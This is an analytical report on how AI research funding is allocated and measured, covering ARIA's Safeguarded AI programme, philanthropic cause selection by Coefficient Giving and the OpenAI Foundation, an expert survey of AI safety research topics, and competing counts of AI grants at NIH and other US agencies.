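Small fields also have few experts to judge their proposals. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, reports in its *Washington Update* that NSF struggles to find reviewers for small research communities and fast-moving technologies. NSF also intends to issue fewer, broader calls, which give applicants more freedom but put small fields into direct competition with large ones. A narrow call protects a small field's money, but it helps only if good researchers apply.

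### Programme directors at DARPA and ARIA

At DARPA a programme begins with an employee's idea. Its programme managers, as it calls its directors, have to persuade the leadership that a problem is worth a budget. They do so by answering a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s:

- What are you trying to do, in plain language?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of that?
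- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed?
- Who cares, and what difference will success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What tests will show progress along the way and success at the end?

These questions help expose vague ideas. A manager who wants to "advance trustworthy AI" has to name a current limitation and a test that a sceptic would accept. But they don't cover whether the same money would do more good on another problem, or whether a company would do the work anyway.

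ARIA, which copied much of DARPA's model, does ask about companies and other funders. It sets three conditions for a programme: the result is unlikely to be achieved without ARIA (a test of additionality), the programme should change people's view of what is possible, and it could bring very large social and economic benefits. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two. Each director publishes a "thesis" that sets out the problem and the approach, then issues calls for parts of the work. The director chooses the teams, sets their technical goals and can redirect them later.

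### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million, about what the AI Security Institute originally planned to spend in one year. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published a thesis in early 2024. He wanted to show that powerful AI could run safety-critical systems, such as electricity grids, under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only with a proof that its actions would stay within agreed limits. Dalrymple hoped that if the demonstrations worked, governments and companies might agree to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

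The work had three parts. Some teams would build the mathematical tools, a non-profit organization would receive £18 million to train AI systems to use them, and other teams would apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed. It had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the needed abilities would soon be developed without ARIA's money. He told a colleague, Nora Ammann, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose no winner. The technology officer suggested stopping at once, Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved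 it on a call.

That decision moved 31% of the programme's budget to the mathematical tools, because ARIA expected a broader toolkit to be a more useful foundation for the next generation of AI. He reasoned that the training work was no less valuable than before but that its additionality had fallen, which closely follows the rule for the next unit of money.

ARIA then shifted the applications towards computer security and dropped a planned second call for physical systems such as energy networks. Ammann became director in 2026 and rewrote the thesis in May. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress and the lower chance of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The new aim is to let large numbers of AI agents write software along with proofs that it is correct. DARPA had shown in an earlier programme that software with such proofs could withstand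 attacks by expert hackers, even in a helicopter, but writing the proofs took people enormous effort.

Ammann wants applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The programme ends in 2027. A more recent version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security software in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break it. ARIA reviews proposals every quarter and may fund none.

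The changes affect how the programme's grants should be classified. Dalrymple originally planned AI safety research, but using AI to build software that resists hackers is mainly a protective use. The programme still contributes to safety research, because its tools also help people check code that AI systems write. However, an analyst who classified the grants by the 2024 thesis would overstate Britain's spending on AI safety.

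### Evidence on directors' discretion

The best evidence comes from ARPA-E, an agency in the US Energy Department that follows DARPA's model but also collects reviewers' scores. The scores let economists compare the directors' choices with the ranking a panel would have produced. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney made this comparison in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* and found that directors preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

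If three reviewers score one proposal 4, 4 and 4 out of 5 and another 5, 5 and 2, both average 4, and a ranking by average score would treat them as equal. An ARPA-E programme director would be more likely to choose the second. This preference suggests that directors accept risks that an average score does not reflect, as the agency wants them to. It does not show that their projects produce better technology, which may take decades to judge.

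*Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), by Goldstein, Kearney, Pierre Azoulay and Erica Fuchs, recommends the model for young technologies with much room to improve, in fields that have a clear mission but where good ideas have trouble reaching the market. Formal proofs for software may fit that description. Research without a definite goal falls outside it, and a director with a three-year term has little reason to support such work.

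The main objection to this model is that directors answer to very few people. Three or four people at ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition, and the public account of their reasons comes from the agency. Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists and losing applicants cannot use it to demand records. A director may also favour familiar people and ideas, and may have left the role before anyone knows whether the programme worked. Dalrymple, for example, handed over after almost three years, with more than a year still to run, although he remains an adviser.

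In its defence, ARIA says fixed terms force directors to act quickly and abandon failing work. It also published both versions of the thesis, so outsiders can see what changed. Panels keep better records, because NSF sends applicants the full reviews without the reviewers' names. But NSF now limits the panel's summary for unsuccessful applicants to three to five sentences, and neither agency has to explain to the public why it chose one theme over another.

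## How philanthropies choose AI causes

A foundation's board controls all of its money, so it can compare causes that a government leaves to separate departments, such as tuberculosis and AI safety. Most foundations instead begin with a fixed subject, a donor's interest or a public worry, and look for good projects within it. The best-known exception is Coefficient Giving, an American funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which compares causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Its largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures reports in *Our Giving* that it has distributed a total of $5 billion.

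### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* explains three criteria for choosing causes. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. A problem is neglected if other donors, companies and governments give it little money or attention, and tractable if extra philanthropic money could bring significant progress. Coefficient Giving treats the criteria as rough guides to cost-effectiveness. Over the past decade it has come to give importance much more weight, and tractability somewhat less, because it found tractability hard to predict a few years ahead.

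80,000 Hours, a British charity that gives career advice, turned the criteria into a formula. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the three factors multiply to the good that an extra dollar does:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

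The factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per dollar. This is the earlier expression *k* × *B* / *x*, where *B* is importance, *k* is tractability and 1/*x* is neglectedness. It assumes that the extra dollar raises total spending on the problem by a full dollar, so it leaves out additionality.

According to Coefficient Giving's figures, for example, cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research funding, $80 billion a year against $800 million. Suppose that tuberculosis kills 1.25 million people a year and cancer 10 million, and that 1% more research on either disease would eventually prevent 0.1% of its deaths.

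| | Tuberculosis | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 1.25 million | 10 million |
| Research spending a year | $800 million | $80 billion |
| Increase from an extra $8 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| Deaths eventually prevented each year | 1,250 | 100 |

If tuberculosis and cancer research are equally tractable, extra money does 12.5 times as much good in tuberculosis research. Cancer research would be the better choice only if it were more than 12.5 times as tractable.

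Before it enters a field, Coefficient Giving interviews experts, reviews the literature and sometimes makes trial grants. It then hires someone to lead the work, and delays entering some fields if it cannot find the right person. It has investigated hundreds of causes since 2012, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. One that passed was lead poisoning, which causes over 1.5 million deaths a year but attracted only $10 million to $15 million in annual philanthropy. There was also direct evidence that the problem could be reduced: a study found that blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric.

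### Objections to the method

Tractability is usually a guess, and reasonable guesses vary widely. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the charity suggests that doubling the resources for an easy problem might reduce its damage by 10% to 100%, while doubling them for a hard one might solve only another 1%. Tractability can therefore vary a hundredfold, far more than the 12.5-fold difference between the two diseases.

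Multiplying the scores for each factor compounds their errors. An early version of 80,000 Hours' method scored causes on three factors, with two points representing a tenfold difference. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 scores put risks from AI more than a thousand times above health in the developing world. But scoring each factor two points too high overstates a cause a thousandfold. 80,000 Hours urged caution about the results.

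The method can also count neglect twice. If an adviser calls tuberculosis research tractable because few people have tried the obvious experiments, the shortage of researchers raises both the tractability score and the neglectedness score. The formula avoids this by basing tractability on the effect of a given percentage increase in spending, but that effect is hard to estimate. To judge the effect of doubling cancer research, for example, an adviser has to imagine what another $80 billion a year would achieve.

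Some critics conclude that funders should estimate the good done per dollar directly whenever they can, because anyone who knows all three factors already knows that figure. Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation frameworks*, objects that the framework does not match reality because donors fund particular projects, which may be much better or worse than the average for their cause. Direct estimates work well for interventions like mosquito nets, where researchers have measured the results. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI safety, so donors there rely most on the three factors, even though they are least able to check them.

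A field may also be neglected for good reason, either because earlier attempts failed or because money does more good elsewhere, for example in clinics that treat tuberculosis with existing drugs. Neglect may also be short-lived, which was ARIA's reason for cancelling its £18 million competition. The formula counts only current spending, so it would not reflect such a change.

These objections are strongest against ranking causes mechanically by score, which Coefficient Giving does not do. It will fund a crowded field if the problem is important enough. It also divides its money among several broad views of what is good, so AI risk cannot receive the whole budget, however high its score. How to divide the money is a moral choice that cannot be settled using the three factors.

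### Coefficient Giving's AI budget

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its commitments to biosecurity rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. Biosecurity work does not always involve AI, and when it does, the use is mainly protective. Grantees may receive the money over several years, so these figures are not yearly payments.

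The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

The formula makes the sixfold rise since 2024 hard to justify. If total spending on AI safety had grown as fast and nothing else had changed, the next dollar would now do a sixth as much good as in 2024. Coefficient Giving responds that other things did change. It now thinks that AI powerful enough to transform society could arrive within a few years, which makes the work more urgent. It also expects a wave of new donors. Because organizations need time to hire and plan, Coefficient Giving believes that money is worth more to them today than in two years, which is a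 reason to give now rather than wait for those donors to pay. This argument about timing is reasonable but depends heavily on a forecast.

Coefficient Giving's programme on AI and global health is much smaller. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call worth $10 million to $30 million for research, policy work and other efforts to help people in poor and middle-income countries benefit from AI and avoid its risks. The call was not meant for new AI tools aimed at specific health outcomes. Coefficient Giving also has large health programmes that do not depend on AI, so its AI grants alone understate its commitment to helping the poor.

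### Other ways of choosing

The Gates Foundation has a fixed mission, mainly health and poverty in poor countries and schooling in the United States. Its staff ask whether AI can help with those problems, and never have to compare a malaria project with alignment research. Wellcome, a British foundation, supports discovery research and work on infectious disease, mental health, and climate and health. It plans to spend £16 billion over the ten years from 2022, but that sum covers all its research, and the plan does not show how much will go to AI. A fixed mission protects funding for humanitarian work when other causes become fashionable, but it also rules out problems the founders did not foresee.

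Schmidt Sciences reflects the scientific interests of its founders, Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. It funds AI, astrophysics, biology, climate science and better research tools. Founders who follow their curiosity can support work with no obvious user, much as a science council does, but nobody has to show that astrophysics needs the money more than flood forecasting.

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon and Omidyar Network, chose democracy, education, culture, work and security as its subjects. As with the Genesis Mission, the list partly reflects who took part. Several of the subjects match what members already fund. Mellon, for example, is a major supporter of the humanities.

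| Funder | Amount | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation, with OpenAI | $50 million | Pledge of January 2026, in money, technology and support, for AI in 1,000 African clinics and nearby communities by 2028 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $125 million | Five-year pledge of 2022 for fellowships on AI and society |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | Grants of 2025 for research on AI safety |
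| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five-year pledge of October 2025 |
| Google.org, Google's charitable arm | $60 million | Offered in early 2026 through two open calls, on AI for science and for government services |

These figures are not comparable enough to rank the funders. The Gates pledge includes technology as well as cash, and the Humanity AI pledge may include grants that members would have made anyway.

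### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any of these, at least on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which values its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It awarded about $41 million that year, or one dollar for every $4,000 it owned. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation began the year with only $14 million in hand and got its stake in a restructuring that October. It also has to sell shares before it can spend the proceeds on research.

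The OpenAI Foundation's giving has grown quickly. In March 2026 its board chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, partly towards an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by December the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. That is still less than 1% of its assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not classed as one.

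| Programme | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | Grants announced in April 2026 |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | Funding announced in 2026 |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | Grants being completed earlier in 2026 |
| Open data for health research | More than $125 million | Grants announced in September 2026 |
| American community groups | $100 million | Two $50 million rounds, the first begun in 2025 |

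The figure for jobs comes from Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, and the figures for community groups come from the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* and *Supporting Communities* (2026). Resilience makes up about 18% of the listed total. It covers protection against engineered disease and cyberattacks, research on AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models, so the share for AI safety research must be smaller.

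The foundation's reasons differ from one programme to another. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue in *Public Data for Health* that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them. This applies Arrow's argument about information to biology. Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that he similarly plans to concentrate on computer security for organizations that cannot afford their own. The case for Alzheimer's is weaker on these grounds. Taylor rightly calls it one of the most heartbreaking diseases families face and one of medicine's toughest problems, but a successful drug would have many paying customers, so the foundation would need to identify research that companies are leaving out.

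The OpenAI Foundation has a conflict of interest because its wealth rises with OpenAI's value, yet it intends to pay for independent tests of AI models that could lower that value. Zaremba is a co-founder of OpenAI. The foundation describes itself as a separate nonprofit that operates independently, but it controls the company. It has taken some precautions, such as letting community groups that win its grants use any company's AI tools, or none. For safety research, a stronger precaution would be to let outsiders choose the grantees and let grantees publish without approval. Google.org is in a similar position, although its budget is much smaller.

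### Asking the experts

A donor that has decided to fund AI safety still has to choose among dozens of research topics. To help donors choose, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers which topics in AI reliability and security deserved funding. They divided the field into 105 topics and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published on them. Only 53 answered, about 10%. Among those who described themselves, roughly half worked at universities, most of the rest worked in companies or non-profit organizations, and one worked in government.

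Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated topics by how much they agreed with two statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The importance statement was that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for the two statements, for a maximum score of 25.

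| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Product | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 to 4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, awareness of the situation and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
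| Testing for cyberattack skills | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

Neglectedness is not scored separately and doesn't need to be. Tractability here means progress per extra $10 million, so a respondent who knows that a topic is short of money should already have taken that into account. A separate score would count the shortage twice.

The $10 million threshold strongly affects the ranking. Respondents rated access control, which limits who can reach a model and what they can do with it, at 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. A security programme may achieve little with $10 million but a great deal with $100 million. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was 16 times the size of the survey's hypothetical investment, so a donor giving at that scale should look closely at topics that scored low on tractability. The threshold for harm also hides differences in scale, since a topic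 that might prevent 200 deaths and one that might prevent 20 million could both score 5.

The exact ranking means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top topic. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, its average importance would have fallen to 4.67 and its product to 19.83, putting it in third place. O'Brien and colleagues say they kept only topics with averages of at least 4 on both statements, yet two of their top 15 have tractability below 4. Multiplying the averages also treats the answers as measured quantities, although "strongly agree" does not mean 25% more importance than "agree".

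Because respondents chose what to rate, many probably rated their own subjects, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody can check. Fifty-two of the 53 found at least one topic both important and tractable, but this is weaker evidence for a donor because the respondents could benefit from new grants. O'Brien and colleagues also call tests for dangerous abilities underfunded, but they did not ask respondents to compare these tests with other uses of the money. Of the 31 respondents who favoured such topics, five volunteered that a lack of money for top talent was the main obstacle.

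The survey is more useful as a list of candidates. Research on hidden or unmeasured abilities and better methods of evaluation both averaged above 4 on each statement. Sixteen people rated the first topic and 14 or 15 rated the second, so the case for them does not depend on three or four people. A donor could start with these two and ask specialists with no stake in either to look for reasons not to fund them. However, respondents answered between December 2024 and early March 2025, and AI agents have since become far more capable. The survey also did not ask whether AI safety deserves more money than other causes, such as tuberculosis.

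### Filling gaps or following fashions

Philanthropy has filled a gap in AI safety funding. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed about four times as much to AI safety as the 2025–26 budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is large by government standards. Donors also supported Redwood Research and Epoch AI before governments had their own safety institutes.

Donors and governments now often pay for the same things. The AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with more than £15 million and has since grown to £27 million. The project's backers include Schmidt Sciences, the AI company Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and UKRI. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities include biological threats, cyberattacks and model safety, all of which were also in the British Treasury's October 2026 package. The Rockefeller Foundation has joined the OpenAI Foundation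 in a $50 million programme on AI for city services, which many governments already fund.

Donors that choose the same cause may be following a fashion, or they may have looked at the same evidence and judged correctly that a danger is growing. A large problem can absorb money from all of them. The better test of their choices is additionality, which is whether a grant pays for work that would otherwise go unfunded. If the Treasury would have paid for a project anyway, a donor's grant only saves the Treasury money. Donors rarely publish estimates of additionality, but Coefficient Giving turns down some subjects because others already fund them well. Its health science team, for example, is unlikely to support work on cancer or diabetes, partly because some diseases already receive a lot of money relative to the harm they do.

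A few large donors can build a small field quickly. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million towards an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. No science council could match that speed, which matters if the danger from AI really is close.

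But the same few people can also steer the field wrongly. If one donor provides 60% of a field's money and wrongly drops a promising approach, that approach can lose more than half its income at once, even if every other donor keeps its grants unchanged. Researchers who see this coming may choose topics they expect the donor to like, and the donor may then mistake their applications for independent evidence that its judgement was right. Coefficient Giving tries to limit the damage by planning for different dates when powerful AI might arrive, and by helping grantees through the change when it closes a programme.

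A second large donor makes researchers less dependent on the first, but the two may choose similar causes. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on disease, previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. He brings experience that a new foundation needs, but he probably also brings some of Coefficient Giving's assumptions about which problems matter.

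## What funded portfolios contain and how they are counted

Budgets, calls and donors' priorities show what funders plan to support. To find out what funders actually supported, analysts use portfolio analysis, sorting grants into categories and adding up the projects or money in each. The results depend heavily on how they sort the grants. Published estimates of AI's share of NIH-funded work range from 2% to 16%, and growth over time explains only part of the gap.

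### The OECD's Fundstat pilot

*Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* (Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues, 2021) was the first large international count. It was a trial of Fundstat, the OECD's database of government-funded research projects, and covered 13 funding streams from eight countries and the European Commission. The funders included NIH, NSF and Britain's research councils, but no defence agency.

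The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* started with two existing lists of AI terms. Software gave each term a set of numbers based on how writers use it, so that words with similar uses had similar numbers. It then searched AI journals, and later the funders' own project records, for words used in similar ways to those on the lists. The researchers added the good candidates and removed the overly ambiguous ones.

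The final list had core terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", and non-core terms, such as "neural network", which can also mean a network of nerve cells. A project counted as AI-related if its abstract contained at least one core term or two non-core terms. A study of neural networks in the mouse brain would count only if its abstract also used another term from the list.

By this rule, AI funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. That 17-fold increase overstates the growth, because some streams had no data for the earlier or later years. The nine streams with data for every year from 2008 to 2018 grew from $525 million to $2.2 billion, or about 15% a year, compared with 17% a year for the full series. NIH and NSF provided more than three-quarters of all the AI money in the study, so the total mainly reflects American civilian research.

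To see what the AI projects were about, the team used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. "Tumour", "scan" and "segmentation" might form one topic, for example. The researchers compared the topics from each agency and settled on 21, which they arranged in five themes:

- general AI techniques, such as machine learning
- fields of AI, such as computer vision
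- medical applications
- other applications, such as business and social science
- prerequisites and impact, such as training and effects on society

Six of the 13 streams funded particular AI fields or techniques most often, and the other seven leaned towards applications. No theme isolates AI safety research or humanitarian use, because topic models group projects by vocabulary and these categories depend on a project's purpose. A project to forecast floods for a poor district may use nearly the same words as one for an insurance company.

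Fundstat has grown since the pilot, but its AI figures appear to stop at 2019, before the boom in large language models. Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19*, used the database to study research funding during the pandemic. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, used it to match projects with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as health and clean energy. They trained their software on a survey in which researchers judged which goals their own work served, so it can link basic research to a goal that the abstract doesn't mention. A similar survey could be used to train software to recognize safety or humanitarian projects.

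### A language model reads the NIH portfolio

In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) identified AI projects with a language model instead of a list of terms. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the title, abstract and key terms of 58,746 projects that NIH funded in fiscal year 2025. They told it to select only projects that developed or applied AI methods, and to leave out those that merely used ordinary statistics or computing. It selected 9,363 projects, or 15.9%. They then gave it a second set of instructions to record what each of these projects used AI for, its subject and its stage.

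| Subject | AI projects | Share of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1,814 | 19.4% |
| Ageing and neurodegenerative disease | 1,572 | 16.8% |
| Mental health and substance use | 1,393 | 14.9% |
| Neuroscience | 1,033 | 11.0% |
| Infectious disease | 1,024 | 10.9% |
| Health disparities and minority health | 536 | 5.7% |

About 79% of the AI projects were in research or development, and 14.7% involved putting AI into clinical use. The figures don't establish any of Nananukul and Kejriwal's three conclusions, which are that NIH gives AI projects a "funding premium", underfunds research on health disparities (differences in health between social groups) and does too little to bring AI to patients.

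The 13.4% premium is the difference between the average AI project ($675,129) and the average non-AI project ($595,135), without adjusting for the type of grant. Suppose that NIH makes only ordinary grants of $500,000 and centre grants of $2 million, and pays the same amounts to AI and non-AI projects. If 6.3% of non-AI projects and 11.7% of AI projects are centres, the averages are about $595,000 and $675,000, and the whole premium comes from the mix of grants.

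NIH grants vary widely in type and size. Annapureddy, Angraal and colleagues (2020), in *The National Institutes of Health funding for clinical research applying machine learning*, found 54 types of award among 535 projects from 2017. The median project received $347,944 and the largest $12.56 million, so a few large awards can raise the average substantially. A fair test would compare AI and non-AI projects with the same award type, institute and length.

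The 5.7% for health disparities is hard to interpret without a benchmark, such as the share of NIH's non-AI projects on the same subject. If that share were 4%, AI researchers would be giving disparities more attention than their colleagues, and if it were 12%, less than half as much. Nananukul and Kejriwal could have measured this share by sorting the non-AI projects in the same way, but they sorted only the AI ones. Disease burden is another possible benchmark.

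The 5.7% is also a share of projects, although the study sometimes describes it as a share of funding. The model first put 41.5% of the AI projects under "Other", and 17.7% remained there after people revised the rules. That is about 1,660 projects, three times as many as in the disparities category, so moving even a small fraction of them into that category could noticeably change the 5.7%.

The 79% figure for AI projects at the research stage has no comparison group either. NIH's job is to fund research, so most of its non-AI projects are probably at that stage too. Hospitals and companies may also pay for much of the later work. The study describes mental health and addiction research as having higher rates of clinical use, at 14.2% and 11.6%, but both are below its average of 14.7%.

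The most useful result is therefore the overall count, which depends on how well GPT-4o-mini identifies AI research. Nananukul and Kejriwal reviewed its output and refined the categories, but they report no test of how often it agreed with human readers.

### The same agency by its own count

NIH has had an official category for machine learning and AI since fiscal year 2019. *National Institutes of Health–Funded Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research, 2019‐2023* (Le, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) uses it to track the agency's spending. Active AI projects rose from 1,229 in 2019 to 3,449 in 2023, and funding rose from $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion. After inflation, AI funding grew by 233%, while NIH's whole budget grew by 12%. AI made up only about 4.7% of the budget in 2023.

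Nananukul and Kejriwal's count for 2025 is 2.7 times as large as Le and colleagues' for 2023. If the number of projects had kept growing at its 2019–2023 rate, about 29% a year, it would have reached roughly 5,800 by 2025. Faster growth may explain some of the other 3,600 projects in the 2025 count, but the language model probably also counted many projects that NIH's own category would leave out.

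The difference in money is even larger. Multiplying Nananukul and Kejriwal's 9,363 projects by their average award gives about $6.3 billion, whereas the official report on federal computing research estimates NIH's AI spending in 2025 at $1.3 billion. An official could support or dispute the claim that NIH neglects AI by choosing which figure to cite.

Le and colleagues' totals are also higher than those NIH publishes for the same category. They added up direct research costs, universities' overheads, subprojects and supplements, and they consider this sum a more complete measure of what NIH spends.

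### How much AI grant money goes to companies

The main evidence on how commercially oriented American grants are comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) examined 235,692 competitive grants from 45 federal agencies that began between January 2017 and May 2023. They took the data from Dimensions, a commercial database whose software assigns each grant to a field of research, and counted as AI the 19,459 grants in the field "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing".

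Schoeberl and Dohmen report that companies received 23% of AI grants and 6% of grants in all other fields combined, a ratio of roughly four to one. But they also report that companies won about 9% of all grants, which implies nearly 8% for the other fields, so the true ratio may be closer to three to one.

Universities' share was about the same in AI as in other fields, around three-quarters. Companies' larger share in AI was therefore offset mainly by smaller shares for hospitals, non-profit organizations and government bodies, which won very few AI grants. Most of the companies were small. Among the 61% that Schoeberl and Dohmen could find in a business database, 78% had 100 employees or fewer, and the true proportion may be higher because such databases often miss small firms.

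Defense agencies generally gave a larger share of their grants to AI than other agencies did, and a larger share of those AI grants to companies. AI made up 28% of the Navy's grants and about a quarter of the Army's and Air Force's, compared with 13% at NSF and 2% at NIH. The share exceeded 30% at DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Seven of the ten agencies that gave companies the largest share of their AI grants belonged to the Defense Department. The Agriculture Department and the Environmental Protection Agency gave all of their AI grants to universities.

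Counting grants rather than money overstates companies' role at the defence agencies, because grants to companies tended to be smaller than those to other recipients. It also overstates AI's place among all grants to companies. AI received 23% of those grants, more than any other field, but only 11% of the money ($4.39 billion), behind materials engineering at 13%.

Whether a grant goes to a company is also a poor guide to the purpose of the research. A small firm may build missile-tracking software that only a government would buy, and a university team may develop a medical scanner it hopes to license. The study shows that companies carry out an unusually large share of grant-funded AI research, especially for the armed forces. But it can't show how much of the research has a commercial aim, and it excludes procurement, in which governments buy finished technology.

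The field labels are another weakness. Schoeberl and Dohmen checked 200 random grants by hand and found the labels reliable enough for their purpose. But only about 8% of all grants were labeled AI, so the sample probably contained 16 or 17 AI grants, too few to measure errors in that category. An AI project on cancer may well be labeled as cancer research, which would help explain the 2% for NIH. Such labeling may also help explain why AI's share of all federal grants stayed at 8% to 9% from 2017 to 2022 in this data, while Le and colleagues found rapid growth at NIH.

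### What counts as an AI grant

| Count of AI at NIH | Period | How it identifies AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annapureddy and colleagues | 2017 | Keywords, then two human readers; clinical research only | 0.8% of NIH's budget |
| Schoeberl and Dohmen | 2017 to May 2023 | Field assigned by a commercial database | 2% of grants |
| Le and colleagues | 2023 | NIH's own category | 4.7% of NIH's budget |
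| Nananukul and Kejriwal | 2025 | Language model reads the abstract | 15.9% of projects |

Keyword searches return many grants that a reader would reject. Annapureddy and colleagues searched NIH's records for 18 terms, including "deep learning" and "random forest", and found 1,960 projects. Two people then read every abstract, and a third settled their disagreements. They kept 535 projects, or 27%. The study was about clinical research, and many of the rejected projects used AI on animals or on purely biological data such as gene sequences, a difference in purpose that the keyword search could not detect.

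Sorting awards automatically by purpose is even harder. Eweje, Byun and colleagues (2022), in *Translatability Analysis of National Institutes of Health–Funded Biomedical Research*, used software to group 16,629 NIH awards for AI by application. The software placed only three-quarters of them in a meaningful group, and its classifications had only fair to moderate agreement with those of human raters.

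Analysts also have to decide whether to count only research about AI or also research that uses it as a tool. NIH's AI budget for 2024, for example, is more than four times as large if it includes the AI inside other programmes. The OECD's pilot counted both, but included projects using existing AI tools only if they made a new contribution to their own field. Le and colleagues cite a survey in which more than three-quarters of scientists used AI in their research, so most grants would soon count as AI if any use qualified.

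In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte and colleagues (2022) had the same difficulty with patents. They compared several ways to identify AI inventions and advised policymakers to consider more than one, because the result depends on how the analyst defines AI.

### Grants that belong to several categories

If NIH awards $1 million for an AI tool that detects lung cancer, its official system can report the full $1 million under both AI and cancer. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) has 332 overlapping categories. The newer Fundstat method splits such a grant between categories, perhaps $600,000 to AI and $400,000 to cancer, so the amounts still add up to $1 million.

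The way projects are counted can greatly change a field's reported share of funding. Official budget statistics assign research money to one main objective, and on that basis the median OECD country spent less than 7% of its research budget on energy and the environment in 2023. When projects were split between objectives, the share was about 20% across the 19 countries and EU programmes in Fundstat, according to the OECD's *Government support and policies for sustainable innovation*. The two figures cover different money, and Fundstat included only 58% of government research funding in 2021. But much of the gap probably arises because splitting allows a battery project that a ministry files under industry to count towards energy as well. AI safety is also likely to be undercounted when each project is assigned to one objective, since much of it takes place inside projects on medicine, robotics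 or software.

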